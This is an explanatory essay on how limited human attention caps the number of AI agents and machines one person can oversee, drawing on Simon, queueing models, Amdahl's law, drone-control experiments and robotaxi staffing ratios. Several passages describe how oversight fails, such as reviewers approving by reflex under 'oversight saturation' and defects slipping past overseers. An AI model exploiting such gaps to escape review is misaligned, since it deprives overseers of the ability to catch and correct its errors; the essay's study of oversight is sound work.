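# Human attention as a limit on automated work: how the cost of oversight grows with the number of tools

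## What does it mean for human attention to limit automated work?

Human attention limits automated work when machines could do more but the people who direct and check them have no time left. An organization can add software and machines at little cost, while each person who supervises them still has the same number of working hours. Some economists and engineers conclude that, past a certain number of tools, adding more produces little extra usable work.

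In *The Human Is the New Bottleneck*, Danjou, a chief executive, describes running between five and twenty AI agents at once. Some draft marketing copy or prepare sales follow-ups, while others work on a personnel policy or a data export. Each finishes within a couple of minutes and then sits idle until he decides what happens next. An agent costs him cents, so he has every reason to start another. But when too many are running, he forgets what the marketing agent was drafting, approves a sales email without really reading it, and thinks least carefully about the decisions that need him most. He can manage about six agents on a good day, but with fifteen he is behind by noon.

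That figure is one man's impression of his own work, but engineers at OpenAI arrived at a similar one. In *An open-source spec for Codex orchestration*, Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock (2026) describe colleagues who each opened several sessions of Codex, the company's coding agent, and moved between them to assign tasks, review results and restart stalled work. Most people could comfortably handle three to five sessions. Beyond that, productivity dropped, and the three engineers identified human attention as the bottleneck. In frantic.im's *Building Symphony*, the engineer who built the system that replaced this way of working recalls that even his smartest colleagues lost track after a few hours on half a dozen tasks. Neither account gives measurements to support the figure of five.

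### Terms

Several everyday words have a fixed meaning in what follows.

- Tool: any software or machine that does part of a person's work, from a single application to an AI agent.
- Agent: an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through other software, with little step-by-step instruction.
- Oversight: all the human work of directing, monitoring, checking and correcting automated work.
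- Monitoring: watching a tool while it runs, ready to step in.
- Checking: judging whether a finished output is right. Economists often call this verification.
- Bottleneck: the step whose capacity sets the output of the whole process, so that speeding up other steps adds little.

Overseeing an agent involves more than reading its results. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found at least four forms of oversight. Developers set limits before the agent started, planned the task with it, watched it run, and reviewed its output. An estimate of the attention oversight takes will therefore be too low if it counts only the final review.

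Suppose a person can spend six hours a day checking outputs and needs ten minutes for each, which allows 36 checks a day. If each agent produces twelve outputs a day, three agents fill the person's checking time, and a fourth adds twelve unchecked outputs to the backlog each day. Faster agents only make the backlog grow sooner. Osmani (2026) makes this point about software teams in *The Orchestration Tax is You*, noting that a person can start an agent with one sentence, but someone still has to judge whether the result is correct and reconcile it with what the other agents changed, and that person handles one thing at a time.

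### Simon's scarcity of attention

The idea goes back to a lecture by Herbert Simon, *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (Simon, 1971). People already complained of having too much information, and Simon recast the problem as a shortage of attention. He argued that information uses up the attention of whoever receives it, much as rabbits use up lettuce, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Attention then has to be rationed, like any other scarce resource.

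Simon argued that most of the cost of information falls on the person who receives it. Conversable Economist (2015) reprints a passage in which he asked his friends to work out what the New York Times cost them, including the hours they spent reading it. If somebody must read what an agent writes, the price of its computing is likewise a poor guide to its full cost.

The other consequence Simon draws is that organisations may spend money speeding up a step that is not the bottleneck. Caulfield (2018), in *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971*, quotes Simon's story of a Foreign Office whose teletype machines fell behind whenever world events were lively. The ministry replaced them with much faster line printers, but apparently nobody asked whether the officials who read the dispatches, up to the Foreign Minister, could cope with the larger volume.

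Simon thought that a computer or a new department could reduce the demand on everyone else's attention, but only if it absorbs more information than it produces, as Little explains in *Information and Attention*. It can do so by storing what others would otherwise have to receive, or by condensing it into something that takes fewer hours to read. Simon's argument therefore supports both the case for a limit and a way around it. Whether agents today absorb more information than they produce is an empirical question that his rule does not answer.

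Karl Deutsch, a political scientist who replied to him at the lecture, broke attention into a series of steps: noticing that something needs a look, keeping track of it, interpreting it, choosing a response, carrying it out, and learning from what followed. A glance at a screen covers only the start of that series. Martin Shubik, an economist who also replied, doubted that more data protects people who cannot use it. He observed that full financial accounts can help a swindler, because the ordinary shareholder does not understand the footnotes. Similarly, a supervisor may have a complete log of an agent's actions without being able to understand it.

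Long before computers, workers who minded several machines faced a version of this problem, because they had to leave the rest unattended while dealing with one that had stopped. Office software created it again at the desk, where each application added its own alerts, settings and reports. Agents now raise it at higher speed. Danjou points out that researchers had studied the problem some twenty years earlier, when they asked how many drones one operator could fly.

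### The argument in four premises

Put as an argument, the claim that attention limits automated work has four premises:

1. Automated work needs some human attention before anyone can rely on it.
2. A person's attention is fixed, and more of it is hard to buy.
3. The attention needed rises at least in proportion to the number of tools.
4. When each tool gets less attention, its results get worse.

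Beyond some number, more tools add little usable work because each one needs human attention, and the total available does not grow. Eventually, a new tool can get attention only by taking it from the others. Their results then get worse, which offsets the gain from the new tool.

That last step requires results to get worse about as fast as the tools multiply, which is a much stronger claim than the fourth premise, that they get worse at all. Suppose ten agents get full attention and 95% of their output is usable, which gives 9.5 agents' worth of work. If twenty agents each get half the attention and 90% of their output is usable, they give 18 agents' worth, so doubling the fleet was worthwhile. The doubling gains nothing only if the usable share falls to about 47%. This arithmetic treats a bad output as worthless. Where a bad output does damage, as a faulty change to a payment system might,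 a smaller drop in quality is enough to cancel the gain.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) gives the most ambitious version of the argument, using a model of the whole economy. In the model, the cost of automating a task falls quickly as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow, while the cost of verifying the result stays tied to human time and experience. The gap between what agents can do and what people can afford to verify therefore widens, and verification replaces intelligence as the limit on growth. On this account, chat, images and short pieces of code caught on first because a person can judge each of them in seconds. The model is theoretical, and its conclusion depends on the assumption that verification stays expensive. Catalini, Hui and Wu name forces that could loosen the limit, including software that compresses an agent's behaviour into signals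 an expert can read quickly.

### Three claims that writers run together

Discussions of this subject often confuse three claims, each of which can be true without the next: that oversight takes human attention, that the attention it takes grows in proportion to the number of tools, and that this need for attention stops automated work from growing.

Some oversight takes the same amount of time regardless of the number of tools. A written rule about which files agents may touch takes an afternoon to draft, whether it governs one agent or a hundred. Even when the time needed grows in proportion to the number of tools, it may not limit the work. If every tool takes five minutes of a person's day, an eight-hour day runs out at 96 tools, but someone who can use only 30 never reaches that limit. A firm with work for 200 can hire two more people, provided that the tools earn more than the extra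 wages. Attention can also limit growth when the amount needed rises less than proportionally. If quadrupling the number of tools doubles the attention needed, a fixed working day still fills up, but at a larger number of tools.

Danjou and Osmani both hold to the strict form of the argument, that attention rises in step with the work, only where a person has to make the same kind of hard choice again and again. Danjou's title and most of his essay concern a ceiling, but he exempts long mechanical jobs, which he can leave running for hours and which need almost none of his attention. Osmani hands isolated tasks to background agents and checks them once at the end, and he separates these from tasks that consist mainly of judgement. Willison (2025), in *Embracing the parallel coding agent lifestyle*, started from the view that his own reviewing speed was the natural bottleneck and doubted that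 a second agent could help him, but within weeks he was starting to run several. His experience does not refute the argument, since he may have been wrong about the benefit. It does show that a person can accept that review takes attention without accepting that it leaves no room for more agents.

### What would count against each premise

The claim that reliable automated work needs human attention can be tested only if "reliable" means having an error rate low enough for the purpose. If it means "checked by a person", the claim is true by definition. Evidence against the claim would be a kind of work in which unchecked outputs do as well as checked ones over a period long enough for hidden faults to appear.

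A team at OpenAI has come some way towards such a case. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a product of about a million lines that three engineers, later seven, built in five months without writing any code by hand. People may review the agents' changes but do not have to. They still set priorities, turn users' complaints into tests of success, and validate outcomes. They also spent every Friday cleaning up poor code until they automated much of that work. Lopopolo adds that nobody yet knows how such a code base holds together over years. The team's attention moved to other stages of the work, and his account leaves unclear how much less attention the work needed overall.

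The premise that attention is fixed is partly a fact about individuals and partly a guess about the labour market. Nobody can add hours to the day, but an employer can hire, and better displays or training might let one person judge more in an hour. The premise would be false if firms that added supervisors in step with their agents kept the same quality and the same output per supervisor. Hiring may be harder than it sounds, for two reasons. First, *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) finds that the strain falls on the person who is legally responsible for the agents, and that it is most acute where one or a few people answer for many agents. Extra readers do not by themselves relieve that person of responsibility. Second, Catalini and colleagues argue that people become expert checkers by first doing routine work, which agents now take over, so the supply of checkers could shrink as demand rises.

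To test whether oversight grows in proportion to the number of tools, one could measure human minutes per tool as that number rises, with quality held constant. A steady fall would count against proportional growth. Kotliarskyi and colleagues report a possible example. Their teams stopped supervising sessions and began assigning whole tasks through a ticket board, with one agent per ticket. On some teams, the number of merged code changes rose by 500% in three weeks. This figure comes from the company itself, covers a short period, and doesn't account for the quality of the changes. The engineers also acknowledge that they could no longer correct an agent partway through a task and that some results were not at all what they wanted.

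The number of decisions handed back to a person may matter more to such a test than the number of tools, because an agent that returns once a day demands far less attention than one that returns every two minutes. The choice of task could also decide the result in advance. *Law at the Speed of AI* reports research by Zhu and colleagues, who found the scaling problem worst where work is easy to do and hard to verify. A fall in minutes per tool on work that a person can judge at a glance would therefore not refute the premise for other work. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) assumes that one person can supervise a single agent in detail but not hundreds, and from there treats oversight as a matter of choosing which agents deserve scrutiny. If supervisors can choose well, their attention may not need to grow in proportion to the number of agents.

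There are plausible reasons why paying less attention to each output would lead to worse results. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "oversight saturation", which occurs when agents produce more than people can review. Reviewers begin to trust the output too readily, repeated approval requests tire them until they approve by reflex, and in time they may lose the skill to judge the work. This state can persist unnoticed well before any particular failure gets through. An experiment would count against the link between attention and results if it cut the review time per output and found the same number of errors in the work people accepted.

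People can also fail for reasons other than lack of time, and an experiment has to separate the two. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw coding agents. They ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and they were about as confident on tasks where they missed faults as on tasks where they caught them. More time spent on the same checks might not have helped them. If this is common, careful reviewers would miss many of the same errors as careless ones, and cutting attention would do less harm than the premise implies, but only because that attention was achieving little.

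## How does the cost of oversight grow as tools are added?

Oversight costs rise in proportion to the number of tools when each tool needs its own upkeep and checking. They rise faster when someone also has to make the tools' work fit together. A simple cost function keeps these effects apart. Let H(n) be the hours a person spends each week overseeing n tools:

H(n) = F + m·n + v·n + k·n(n−1)/2

Here F is a fixed overhead, m is the weekly upkeep of one tool, v is the time it takes each week to check one tool's output, and k is the time it takes to reconcile the work of two tools. With n tools, there are n(n−1)/2 pairs.

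### What each term covers

The fixed overhead is work that a person does once for all the tools, such as writing the rule about which files agents may touch. The average cost of oversight per tool falls at first because more tools share this overhead.

Upkeep covers each tool's own instructions, permissions, updates and repairs. Copies that share one configuration add no upkeep of their own. Ten agents with different jobs need ten sets of instructions, but ten copies of a translation agent need only one, which counts as fixed overhead.

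A person doesn't need to check a tool's output when a machine can test it, or when a mistake would matter less than the time spent looking for it. Otherwise, checking time grows in proportion to the number of tools as long as a person reads the same share of each tool's output. Reading a smaller share as tools are added would slow that growth.

Cutting one of these costs can raise another. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that when agents no longer ask for approval at every step, the work of verification moves elsewhere. Some of it goes into deciding what the agent may do without confirmation, and some into repairing unintended effects afterwards. Removing approval prompts may therefore save checking time but add upkeep, so a firm that measures only the time its staff spend on approvals will overstate the saving.

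Reconciling is the only term that grows faster than the number of tools. Two coding agents may each make a correct change and still break each other's work, so someone has to compare the changes. Quadrupling the tools from five to twenty raises the number of pairs from 10 to 190. The term is zero when no tool touches another's work, as with the isolated tasks that Osmani gives to background agents. It grows only in proportion to the number of tools if each tool overlaps with only a few others, however many tools there are. If every tool overlaps with three others, twenty tools make 30 pairs to check and forty make 60.

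Unrelated tools can still slow each other down because they wait for the same person. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, give the example of two coding agents that stop at the same moment. One is building a sales report and needs to know which time zone defines a business day. The other is building a checkout page and needs to know whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Wang and colleagues calculate what each task would cost if it had a person to itself, then add a "pairwise price of shared attention" for every two tasks that share a person.

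In the simplest case, neither agent can find the answer itself and neither has other work to do. The price is then the smaller of the two tasks' delay costs, divided by the chance that the person is available in a given period. Suppose delay costs 4 per period on one task and 1 on the other, and the person is available half the time. The person should answer the question with the higher delay cost first. The other task then waits two extra periods on average, so the price is 2. Adding up the prices for n identical tasks gives the same n(n−1)/2 pattern as the reconciling term. However, this total is a queueing cost and adds nothing to the hours in H(n). The sum is also exact only in special cases, such as this one or when at most two questions remain open.

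Wang and colleagues also find that the number of questions an agent should ask depends on what other work it has. An idle agent should often search old records before it interrupts anyone. An agent with other work may do better to ask at once and carry on while it waits. In one worked case, the chance that the person has to answer rises from 50% to 75% when the agent is given one extra unit of work. The cost function treats m and v as constants, but changes in how a firm uses its agents can raise or lower them.

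### A worked example

Suppose the fixed overhead is 2 hours a week, and each tool takes half an hour of upkeep and one hour of checking. Each pair of tools takes 0.05 hours, or three minutes, to reconcile. Each tool produces work that would take three hours by hand. These numbers are illustrative, not measured.

| Tools | Upkeep and checking (hours) | Reconciling (hours) | Total oversight, with overhead (hours) | Work produced (hours' worth) | Work produced minus oversight |
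|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| 10 | 15 | 2.25 | 19.25 | 30 | 10.75 |
| 19 | 28.5 | 8.55 | 39.05 | 57 | 17.95 |
| 20 | 30 | 9.5 | 41.5 | 60 | 18.5 |
| 30 | 45 | 21.75 | 68.75 | 90 | 21.25 |
| 40 | 60 | 39 | 101 | 120 | 19 |

A 40-hour week is full at 19 tools. A twentieth would take 2.45 hours, with 1.5 for its own upkeep and checking and 0.95 for reconciling it with the other 19. It would produce three hours' worth of work, so it would be worth adding, but there is no time left for it. Each further tool takes slightly more attention than the one before. The thirty-first takes exactly the three hours it returns, so extra tools add value up to about 30.

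The gap between 19 and 30 tools reflects how scarce attention has become. Economists call the value of one more unit of a scarce resource its shadow price. At 19 tools, an extra hour of attention would go towards the twentieth tool, which does 3 hours' worth of work for 2.45 hours of attention, so the shadow price is about 1.22 hours of work per hour of attention. An hour of the overseer's time is then worth more than an hour of the work the tools replace, even if the firm pays the same wage for both. If a tool wastes an hour of the overseer's week with needless questions, the firm loses about 1.22 hours' worth of work elsewhere. With more hours of attention available, the shadow price would fall, reaching 1 hour of work per hour of attention at about 30 tools.

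A firm that looks only at averages could add too many tools. *Avatar Intelligence* (2026) proposes measuring the oversight burden as the human work an agent requires divided by the human work of doing the task without it. A ratio above 1 means the agent creates more work than it saves. In the example, a single tool scores 1.17 because it bears the whole overhead, ten tools score 0.64, and forty score 0.84. Forty tools still look worthwhile on this measure, although the last nine each require more attention than they save.

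The example also gives a rough idea of which improvements help most. Halving the checking time raises the limit from 19 tools to 24, while halving the reconciling time raises it only to 21. If each tool instead produces twice as much and therefore needs twice the checking, the person can oversee only 13 tools, and total output rises only from 57 to 78 hours' worth.

### Can a firm hire more overseers?

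The main objection to this argument is that a firm can hire more people. If the tools never need reconciling, oversight in the example takes 2 + 1.5n hours, so one person can oversee 25 tools. A firm with 1,000 tools needs 40 overseers, each spending about 40 hours to get 75 hours' worth of work. Oversight is then a constant cost per tool, like electricity. It reduces the profit from every tool by the same amount, so the firm can keep growing. I see no good answer to this objection for separate, repetitive work that many people can judge. For that kind of work, the limit of 19 or 25 tools applies to one person, not to the firm.

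The objection weakens when all the tools contribute to one product. Two overseers with 19 tools each spend 78.1 hours a week between them, but reconciling the 361 pairs made up of one tool from each group takes another 18 hours, which neither overseer has. Even if a third person supplied those hours, the product would gain nothing from tools beyond about 30, because each would take more attention than it returned. The firm would do better to divide the product into parts that rarely affect one another.

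The overseers also have to coordinate with each other. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, models a team in which every pair of people spends time coordinating, and this time rises with their agents' output because the team has to fit all of it together. For one task of fixed size, the team that finishes soonest has 100 people without AI and about 18 when agents make each person ten times as productive. The time to finish falls only from 100 units to about 55. Liang chose these parameters for illustration, so the direction of the result matters more than its size.

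Economists have studied a similar limit on the size of firms. Van Zandt and Radner (1999), in *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale*, show when a large firm does worse than several small ones, even though it can copy what they do. In their model, a firm has to forecast the total demand of many sales offices in every period. Suppose demand at each office is independent. If data cost money but calculation takes no time, a large firm can repeat the one-office procedure for every office at a constant average cost. If calculation does take time, someone must combine the separate forecasts, and by then the information is older. Beyond a certain size, the firm then does better to split up.

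Hiring does not remove that delay. Van Zandt and Radner quote the economist Nicholas Kaldor, who argued in 1934 that a coordinating decision "must therefore pass through a single brain". In their own model, the delay comes from combining information, so it can arise even when many people share the work and no one is overloaded. They find an exception when every office's demand follows a common trend. One forecast can then serve all the offices, and larger firms can do better. In terms of the cost function, the forecast is a fixed overhead that more offices share. Their model concerns forecasting in firms, so applying it to AI agents is an analogy.

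A hard limit therefore appears only where a firm cannot duplicate the attention it needs. One such case is work that depends on what a particular person wants, because a second overseer cannot supply that person's preferences. Danjou could hire someone to check his agents' marketing copy for errors, but a new employee would have to ask him what the company should be saying. Liang gives the example of telling an agent to build an app that earns $100,000 a year. That goal can leave out preferences the person hasn't yet recognized. They may object to a legally doubtful app, or to one that collapses after six months, and not know this until the agent proposes it.

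In the other case, expertise is scarce, and a firm that hires an expert away from another adds nothing to the total. Catalini and colleagues call the supply of human oversight "dangerously inelastic", meaning that it hardly grows when demand for it rises. Besides the loss of junior training, they point to experts who turn their own knowledge into data for training the systems that replace them. They do not expect firms to stop at the limit, because a firm keeps the gains from deploying unchecked agents while other people bear part of the risk. If they are right, a shortage of checkers would cause hidden faults, and counting idle agents would miss it. This is a theoretical prediction, and the model alone cannot show how common such behaviour is.

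### Amdahl's law

The cost function gives the number of tools that one person can oversee. To find out how much faster a single job gets, engineers use Amdahl's law, named after the computer scientist Gene Amdahl. In 1967 he observed that the part of a program that must run in sequence limits the gain from adding processors. With people in place of the sequential part, the law is:

S = 1/(h + (1−h)/a)

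S is the overall speed-up, h is the share of the work that only a person can do, and a is the factor by which machines speed up the rest. Take a ten-hour job in which two hours need a person, so that h = 0.2. If machines do the other eight hours' work ten times faster, that part takes 0.8 hours and the whole job takes 2.8, a speed-up of about 3.6. If machines do it a hundred times faster, the speed-up rises to only 4.8, and it cannot exceed 5 while the two human hours remain. Halving the human part to one hour gives a speed-up of 5.3, even if machines do the rest only ten times faster.

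Electric's *amdahls law for ai agents* (2026), a company blog post, applies Amdahl's law to coding agents. It quotes Armin Ronacher, creator of the Flask web framework, who now starts parallel agents less often than he used to because "it's only so much my mind can review". Automation can create human work such as this reviewing, which the simple calculation leaves out. If reviewing the machines' output adds an hour, the ten-hour job takes 3.8 hours instead of 2.8, and the speed-up falls from 3.6 to 2.6.

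The ceiling is very sensitive to h, and people rarely know h accurately. Liang uses the law to explain an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that AI could compress a century of biological progress into five to ten years. If 10% of scientific work is insight that machines cannot speed up, the ceiling is a tenfold speedup, and a century of progress takes ten years. Reaching five years would require a share of 5%. A difference of five percentage points in this share, which nobody has measured, could therefore account for Amodei's whole range.

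Amdahl's law also assumes a job of fixed size. Liang notes the computer scientist John Gustafson's counterpoint that people can use extra processors to do more work in the same time. Suppose the person still spends two hours, and the machines spend eight hours working at ten times human speed. Together they do 82 hours' worth of human work in ten hours, a gain of 8.2, compared with 3.6 for the fixed job. But this holds only if the additional machine work needs no additional human attention, which is the point in dispute in the argument about oversight.

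### Liang's novelty bottleneck

Liang's main model, written with the help of the AI model Claude, gives a reason to expect larger jobs to need more attention. In the model, one person directs agents on a single task, and the size of the task grows instead of the number of tools. Liang treats the task as E separate decisions. An agent can guess what the person wants on some of them from its training and instructions, but the person has to specify the rest. Liang calls the share the person has to specify "novelty" and writes it as ν, the Greek letter nu.

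Human effort in the model has four parts: specifying what is wanted, checking the output, correcting errors, and dividing the task into pieces that agents can handle. Liang argues or assumes that each part is proportional to E, which gives:

H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d)·E

The three constants c_v, c_c and c_d are the checking, correcting and dividing effort per decision. The model rests on five assumptions:

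- The decisions are roughly independent, and each takes a constant amount of effort to specify.
- Each decision is either novel or routine, and the novel share is constant.
- Checking takes effort in proportion to the amount of output.
- The person knows what they want and communicates it to the agent.
- The agent does not learn during the task.

From these Liang concludes that human effort either grows in proportion to the task or stays constant, with no smooth middle ground. Suppose the four coefficients add up to 0.5. A task of 1,000 decisions then takes 500 units of human effort, and a task of 2,000 takes 1,000. A much better agent might cut the sum to 0.05, reducing the effort to 50 and 100 units. This saves 90% of the effort, but doubling the task still doubles what remains. Effort stops growing with the task only when all four coefficients are zero, meaning a person doesn't have to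 specify, check, correct or divide the work at all.

This is what Liang means by saying that better agents change the coefficient and not the exponent. The coefficient is the effort per decision. The exponent is the power of E to which effort is proportional. With an exponent of 1, twice the task takes twice the effort, and with an exponent of one half, four times the task takes twice the effort. In Liang's simulations, a more capable agent that corrects many of its own mistakes reduces effort per decision from 0.84 to 0.36, but the exponent stays at about 1. Specifying the novel decisions accounts for 0.30 of the remaining 0.36, so further gains in accuracy would save little. The simulations illustrate the model but don't test it, because they assign the same average effort to each decision and so could hardly have produced any other exponent.

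A cost of oversight that is proportional in theory may be too small to limit anybody in practice, because the coefficient can fall a long way as agents improve. Liang considers an agent that completes each step correctly with a fixed probability, and a person who steps in before the chance that it has made no errors since the last check drops below 80%. At 95% reliability per step, the person has to check every 4 steps, or 250 times in 1,000 steps. At 99%, they check every 22 steps, and at 99.9%, every 223 steps, or about four times in 1,000. Liang concludes that checks become less frequent only slowly as agents improve, but by this formula they become about ten times rarer each time the error rate falls by a factor of ten.

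The result depends most on the assumption that the novel share stays constant as the task grows. Liang acknowledges that the linearity is "assumed into the model" through constant effort per decision and a constant novel share. If 10% of decisions are novel at every size, a task of 100 decisions needs 10 from the person and a task of 10,000 needs 1,000. But if the share shrinks to 1% for the larger task, because later decisions resemble earlier ones, the person makes only 100 decisions. A task 100 times larger then takes ten times the effort to specify. The model rules out this intermediate growth, but it becomes possible once the share can vary.

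Liang replies that a graded version of novelty would not help, because any positive chance that a decision needs a person keeps effort proportional to the task. This holds only if that chance does not shrink as the task grows. Liang considers learning during the task the most likely way for the model to fail. If the chance that the agent needs help were inversely proportional to the number of decisions already made, a task of 1,000 decisions would need a person for about 7 of them, and a task of a million for about 14. Liang judges that no current system learns this way. Total effort would grow more slowly than the task only if checking and correcting did too.

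Human effort could also grow more slowly than the task if one instruction settles many decisions. A person who tells an agent to follow the company's style guide does not have to decide on every sentence. Liang accepts that such instructions could greatly reduce the effort of specifying, but expects that effort to remain almost proportional to the task "in practice", and gives no derivation or data for this. The studies Liang cites in support mostly compare work with and without AI tools, or success rates on easier and harder tasks. As Liang reports them, none measures how human effort changes with the size of the task, so they cannot show whether the novel share stays constant.

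## How many automated systems can one person supervise?

The number depends mainly on how long each system can run without help and how long a person takes to help it. In simulations, people have controlled from one to twelve drones. Waymo, the robotaxi company, has about 43 cars for each remote assistant on duty. The two figures describe different jobs, because Waymo's assistants answer occasional questions while a drone operator has to follow a mission as it changes.

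The cost function counts only a person's hours, so it leaves out the time agents spend waiting for that person. This waiting also limits how many agents are worth running.

### Fan-out

The usual estimate comes from research on people who control several robots. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define a robot's neglect time as how long it can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is the human time it needs each time it asks for attention. Together they give the fan-out, the number of robots that one person can keep busy:

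fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

An agent that runs for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of help takes up 5 of every 25 minutes, or a fifth of a person's time, so its fan-out is 5.

By the same formula, a larger fleet leaves less time for each decision. If each of Danjou's agents runs for two minutes, he can spend at most 24 seconds on each decision if he wants to keep six agents busy, and less than nine seconds if he wants to keep fifteen busy.

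In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood tested the idea on simulated robots searching a maze. Eight people at a time competed for cash prizes, each using 18 robots to find ten hidden targets. The simplest robots stopped at every obstacle, and people kept an average of 1.5 of them moving. Robots that could plan a route around nearby obstacles raised the average to 5.1, and to 9.1 in a maze with fewer obstacles. A smaller display, which forced people to scroll, cut the average for planning robots from 5.1 to 4.0. The number of robots one person can supervise therefore depends on the task, the robot and the screen.

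Earlier participants, who did not race, kept fewer robots moving, even though videotapes showed they could have done better. A fan-out measured in a race is probably higher than most people could sustain through a working day.

Olsen and Wood also found that a robot's neglect time in practice was shorter than the time it could run alone, because people redirected robots that were heading for a dead end and gave short tasks to robots they did not trust with longer ones. An agent that can work unaided for an hour has a neglect time of ten minutes if its supervisor checks on it every ten minutes.

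### The queue for one person's attention

Fan-out is an upper bound because it assumes that agents never need help at the same time. If every agent ran for exactly 20 minutes and then needed exactly 5 minutes of help, a person could stagger five of them so that four were always running while the person helped the fifth. Real agents stop at irregular times, so sometimes several wait at once and at other times none needs help.

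Queueing theorists call this the machine-interference problem, in which one attendant serves N machines that stop at random. The standard version assumes that running times and helping times are independent and follow an exponential distribution, in which short times are common and a few are very long. The calculation below is for five agents that run for an average of 20 minutes between stops and need an average of 5 minutes of help at each stop.

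1. Suppose k agents are stopped. The other 5 − k are running, and each stops once every 20 minutes on average, so new stops occur at a rate of (5 − k)/20 a minute. The person finishes helping agents at a rate of 1/5 a minute.
2. Over a long period, the number of stopped agents must rise from k to k + 1 as often as it falls back again. The share of time with k + 1 agents stopped is therefore the share with k stopped, multiplied by (5 − k)/4.
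3. Give the state with no agents stopped a weight of 1. The weights for one to five stopped agents are then 1.25, 1.25, 0.94, 0.47 and 0.12, and all six add up to 5.02. Since 1/5.02 is about 0.2, the person has nothing to do 20% of the time and is busy for the other 80%.
4. A person who is busy 80% of the time completes about 9.6 five-minute interactions an hour. Each one starts a run that lasts 20 minutes on average, which makes 192 minutes of running in every hour, or 3.2 agents running at any moment.
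5. The other 1.8 agents are stopped, which adds up to 108 minutes of stopped time an hour. Spread over 9.6 stops, that is about 11 minutes each. The agent spends 5 of those minutes getting help and about 6 waiting for it.

The same steps give the results for other numbers of agents.

| Agents | Average number running | Share of the person's time in use | Average wait for help (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
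| 1 | 0.8 | 20% | 0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 38% | 1 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 69% | 4 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 80% | 6 |
| 6 | 3.5 | 88% | 9 |
| 8 | 3.9 | 97% | 16 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 99% | 25 |

At most 4 agents can be running, because a person who never rests starts one 20-minute run every 5 minutes. Fan-out is 5 because it also counts the agent that the person is helping. Going from five agents to ten raises the average number running by only 0.8 and quadruples the average wait for help. Someone with ten agents is almost never free but gets little more done than someone with six.

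### Regaining context

The queue model also leaves out the time a person loses when turning from one agent to the next. Osmani estimates that a person needs minutes to reload an agent's context after being away from it, and never reloads it perfectly. If that takes two minutes per visit, each interaction lasts 7 minutes instead of 5, and fan-out drops from 5 to 3.9. With five agents, the average number running falls from 3.2 to 2.6, and the wait doubles to about 12 minutes.

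Each visit may also take longer as the number of agents grows. Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into four parts: checking all the robots to decide which needs attention, recalling what that one was doing, solving its problem, and giving the command. The first two should take longer with more robots, and their data fit this expectation. As they made one type of robot faster, the number people could keep moving fell from 4.4 to 1.6, and the estimated effort per interaction fell by more than a quarter.

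Suppose each agent after the first adds half a minute to every interaction. With five agents, an average of 2.6 are running at any time, but with ten, only 2.1 are, because each interaction takes nine and a half minutes. Extra agents would add nothing if interaction time stayed constant, but they reduce the number running when it grows. This could explain why OpenAI's engineers saw productivity drop beyond three to five sessions instead of levelling off, though they did not measure how long each interaction took.

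### Experiments with drones

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, measured how much waiting lowers the estimate of how many drones (UAVs) one person can supervise. Twelve people each supervised four simulated aircraft on a mission to destroy air defences. The aircraft flew planned routes by themselves, and the operator changed the plan when targets or threats moved. Each person did two half-hour sessions, one with seven such changes and one with thirteen. The level of computer support also varied, from a plain table of times to a system that armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds.

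The study measured three kinds of delay. An aircraft waited 82 seconds on average while the operator worked out a solution and sent it, 35 seconds while the operator finished with another aircraft, and 264 seconds when the operator had not noticed that it needed help. Some operators left an aircraft circling because they had forgotten to fire, and others let one fly into a danger zone. These unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of all waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one.

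Cummings and Mitchell then added the waits to the interaction time in the fan-out formula:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

The estimated number of aircraft that one person could control fell by between 36% and 67%, depending on the computer support. The drop was smallest with the system that fired unless the operator vetoed it, but even then operators failed to notice some problems.

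The formula somewhat overstates the time lost to queues, because it counts queueing time as lost even though the operator is helping another aircraft. Queues made up only about a tenth of the waiting, so correcting for this would change little. The sample is a bigger concern, because only three people used each level of support and none had flown drones operationally. The simulation also ran several times faster than a real mission, which may have left operators less time to notice problems. Cummings and Mitchell warn against applying the numbers to other settings, and they could not separate the time people needed to regain context from the rest of the interaction.

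The finding about unnoticed problems matters for AI agents because the queue model assumes that the person sees every stop immediately. An agent that sends a message when it needs a decision avoids much of the delay in noticing. But if it works on the wrong task without asking, its supervisor may take as long to notice as the operators whose aircraft flew into danger.

Earlier experiments that Cummings and Mitchell cite put the limit at one to twelve aircraft, or one to eight ground vehicles, depending partly on how automated the vehicles were. Other studies they cite found that operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. With the 20-minute runs and 5-minute interactions above, a person reaches that level with four agents, one fewer than the fan-out. Someone who supervises five will probably also make worse decisions.

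### Remote staff for driverless vehicles

Driverless vehicles are the largest current test of one person supporting many machines. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies how their remote staff work. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its specialists give advice when a truck requests it, such as at an unusual road closure, but cannot drive the truck. If nobody answers, the truck is designed to stop somewhere safe. This makes it much easier for one person to support many trucks, because a late answer delays a truck but should not cause a crash.

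Only Waymo gave figures from which a ratio can be calculated. Its *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per assistant. The number of cars on the road per assistant is lower, since the fleet presumably includes cars that are charging or under repair.

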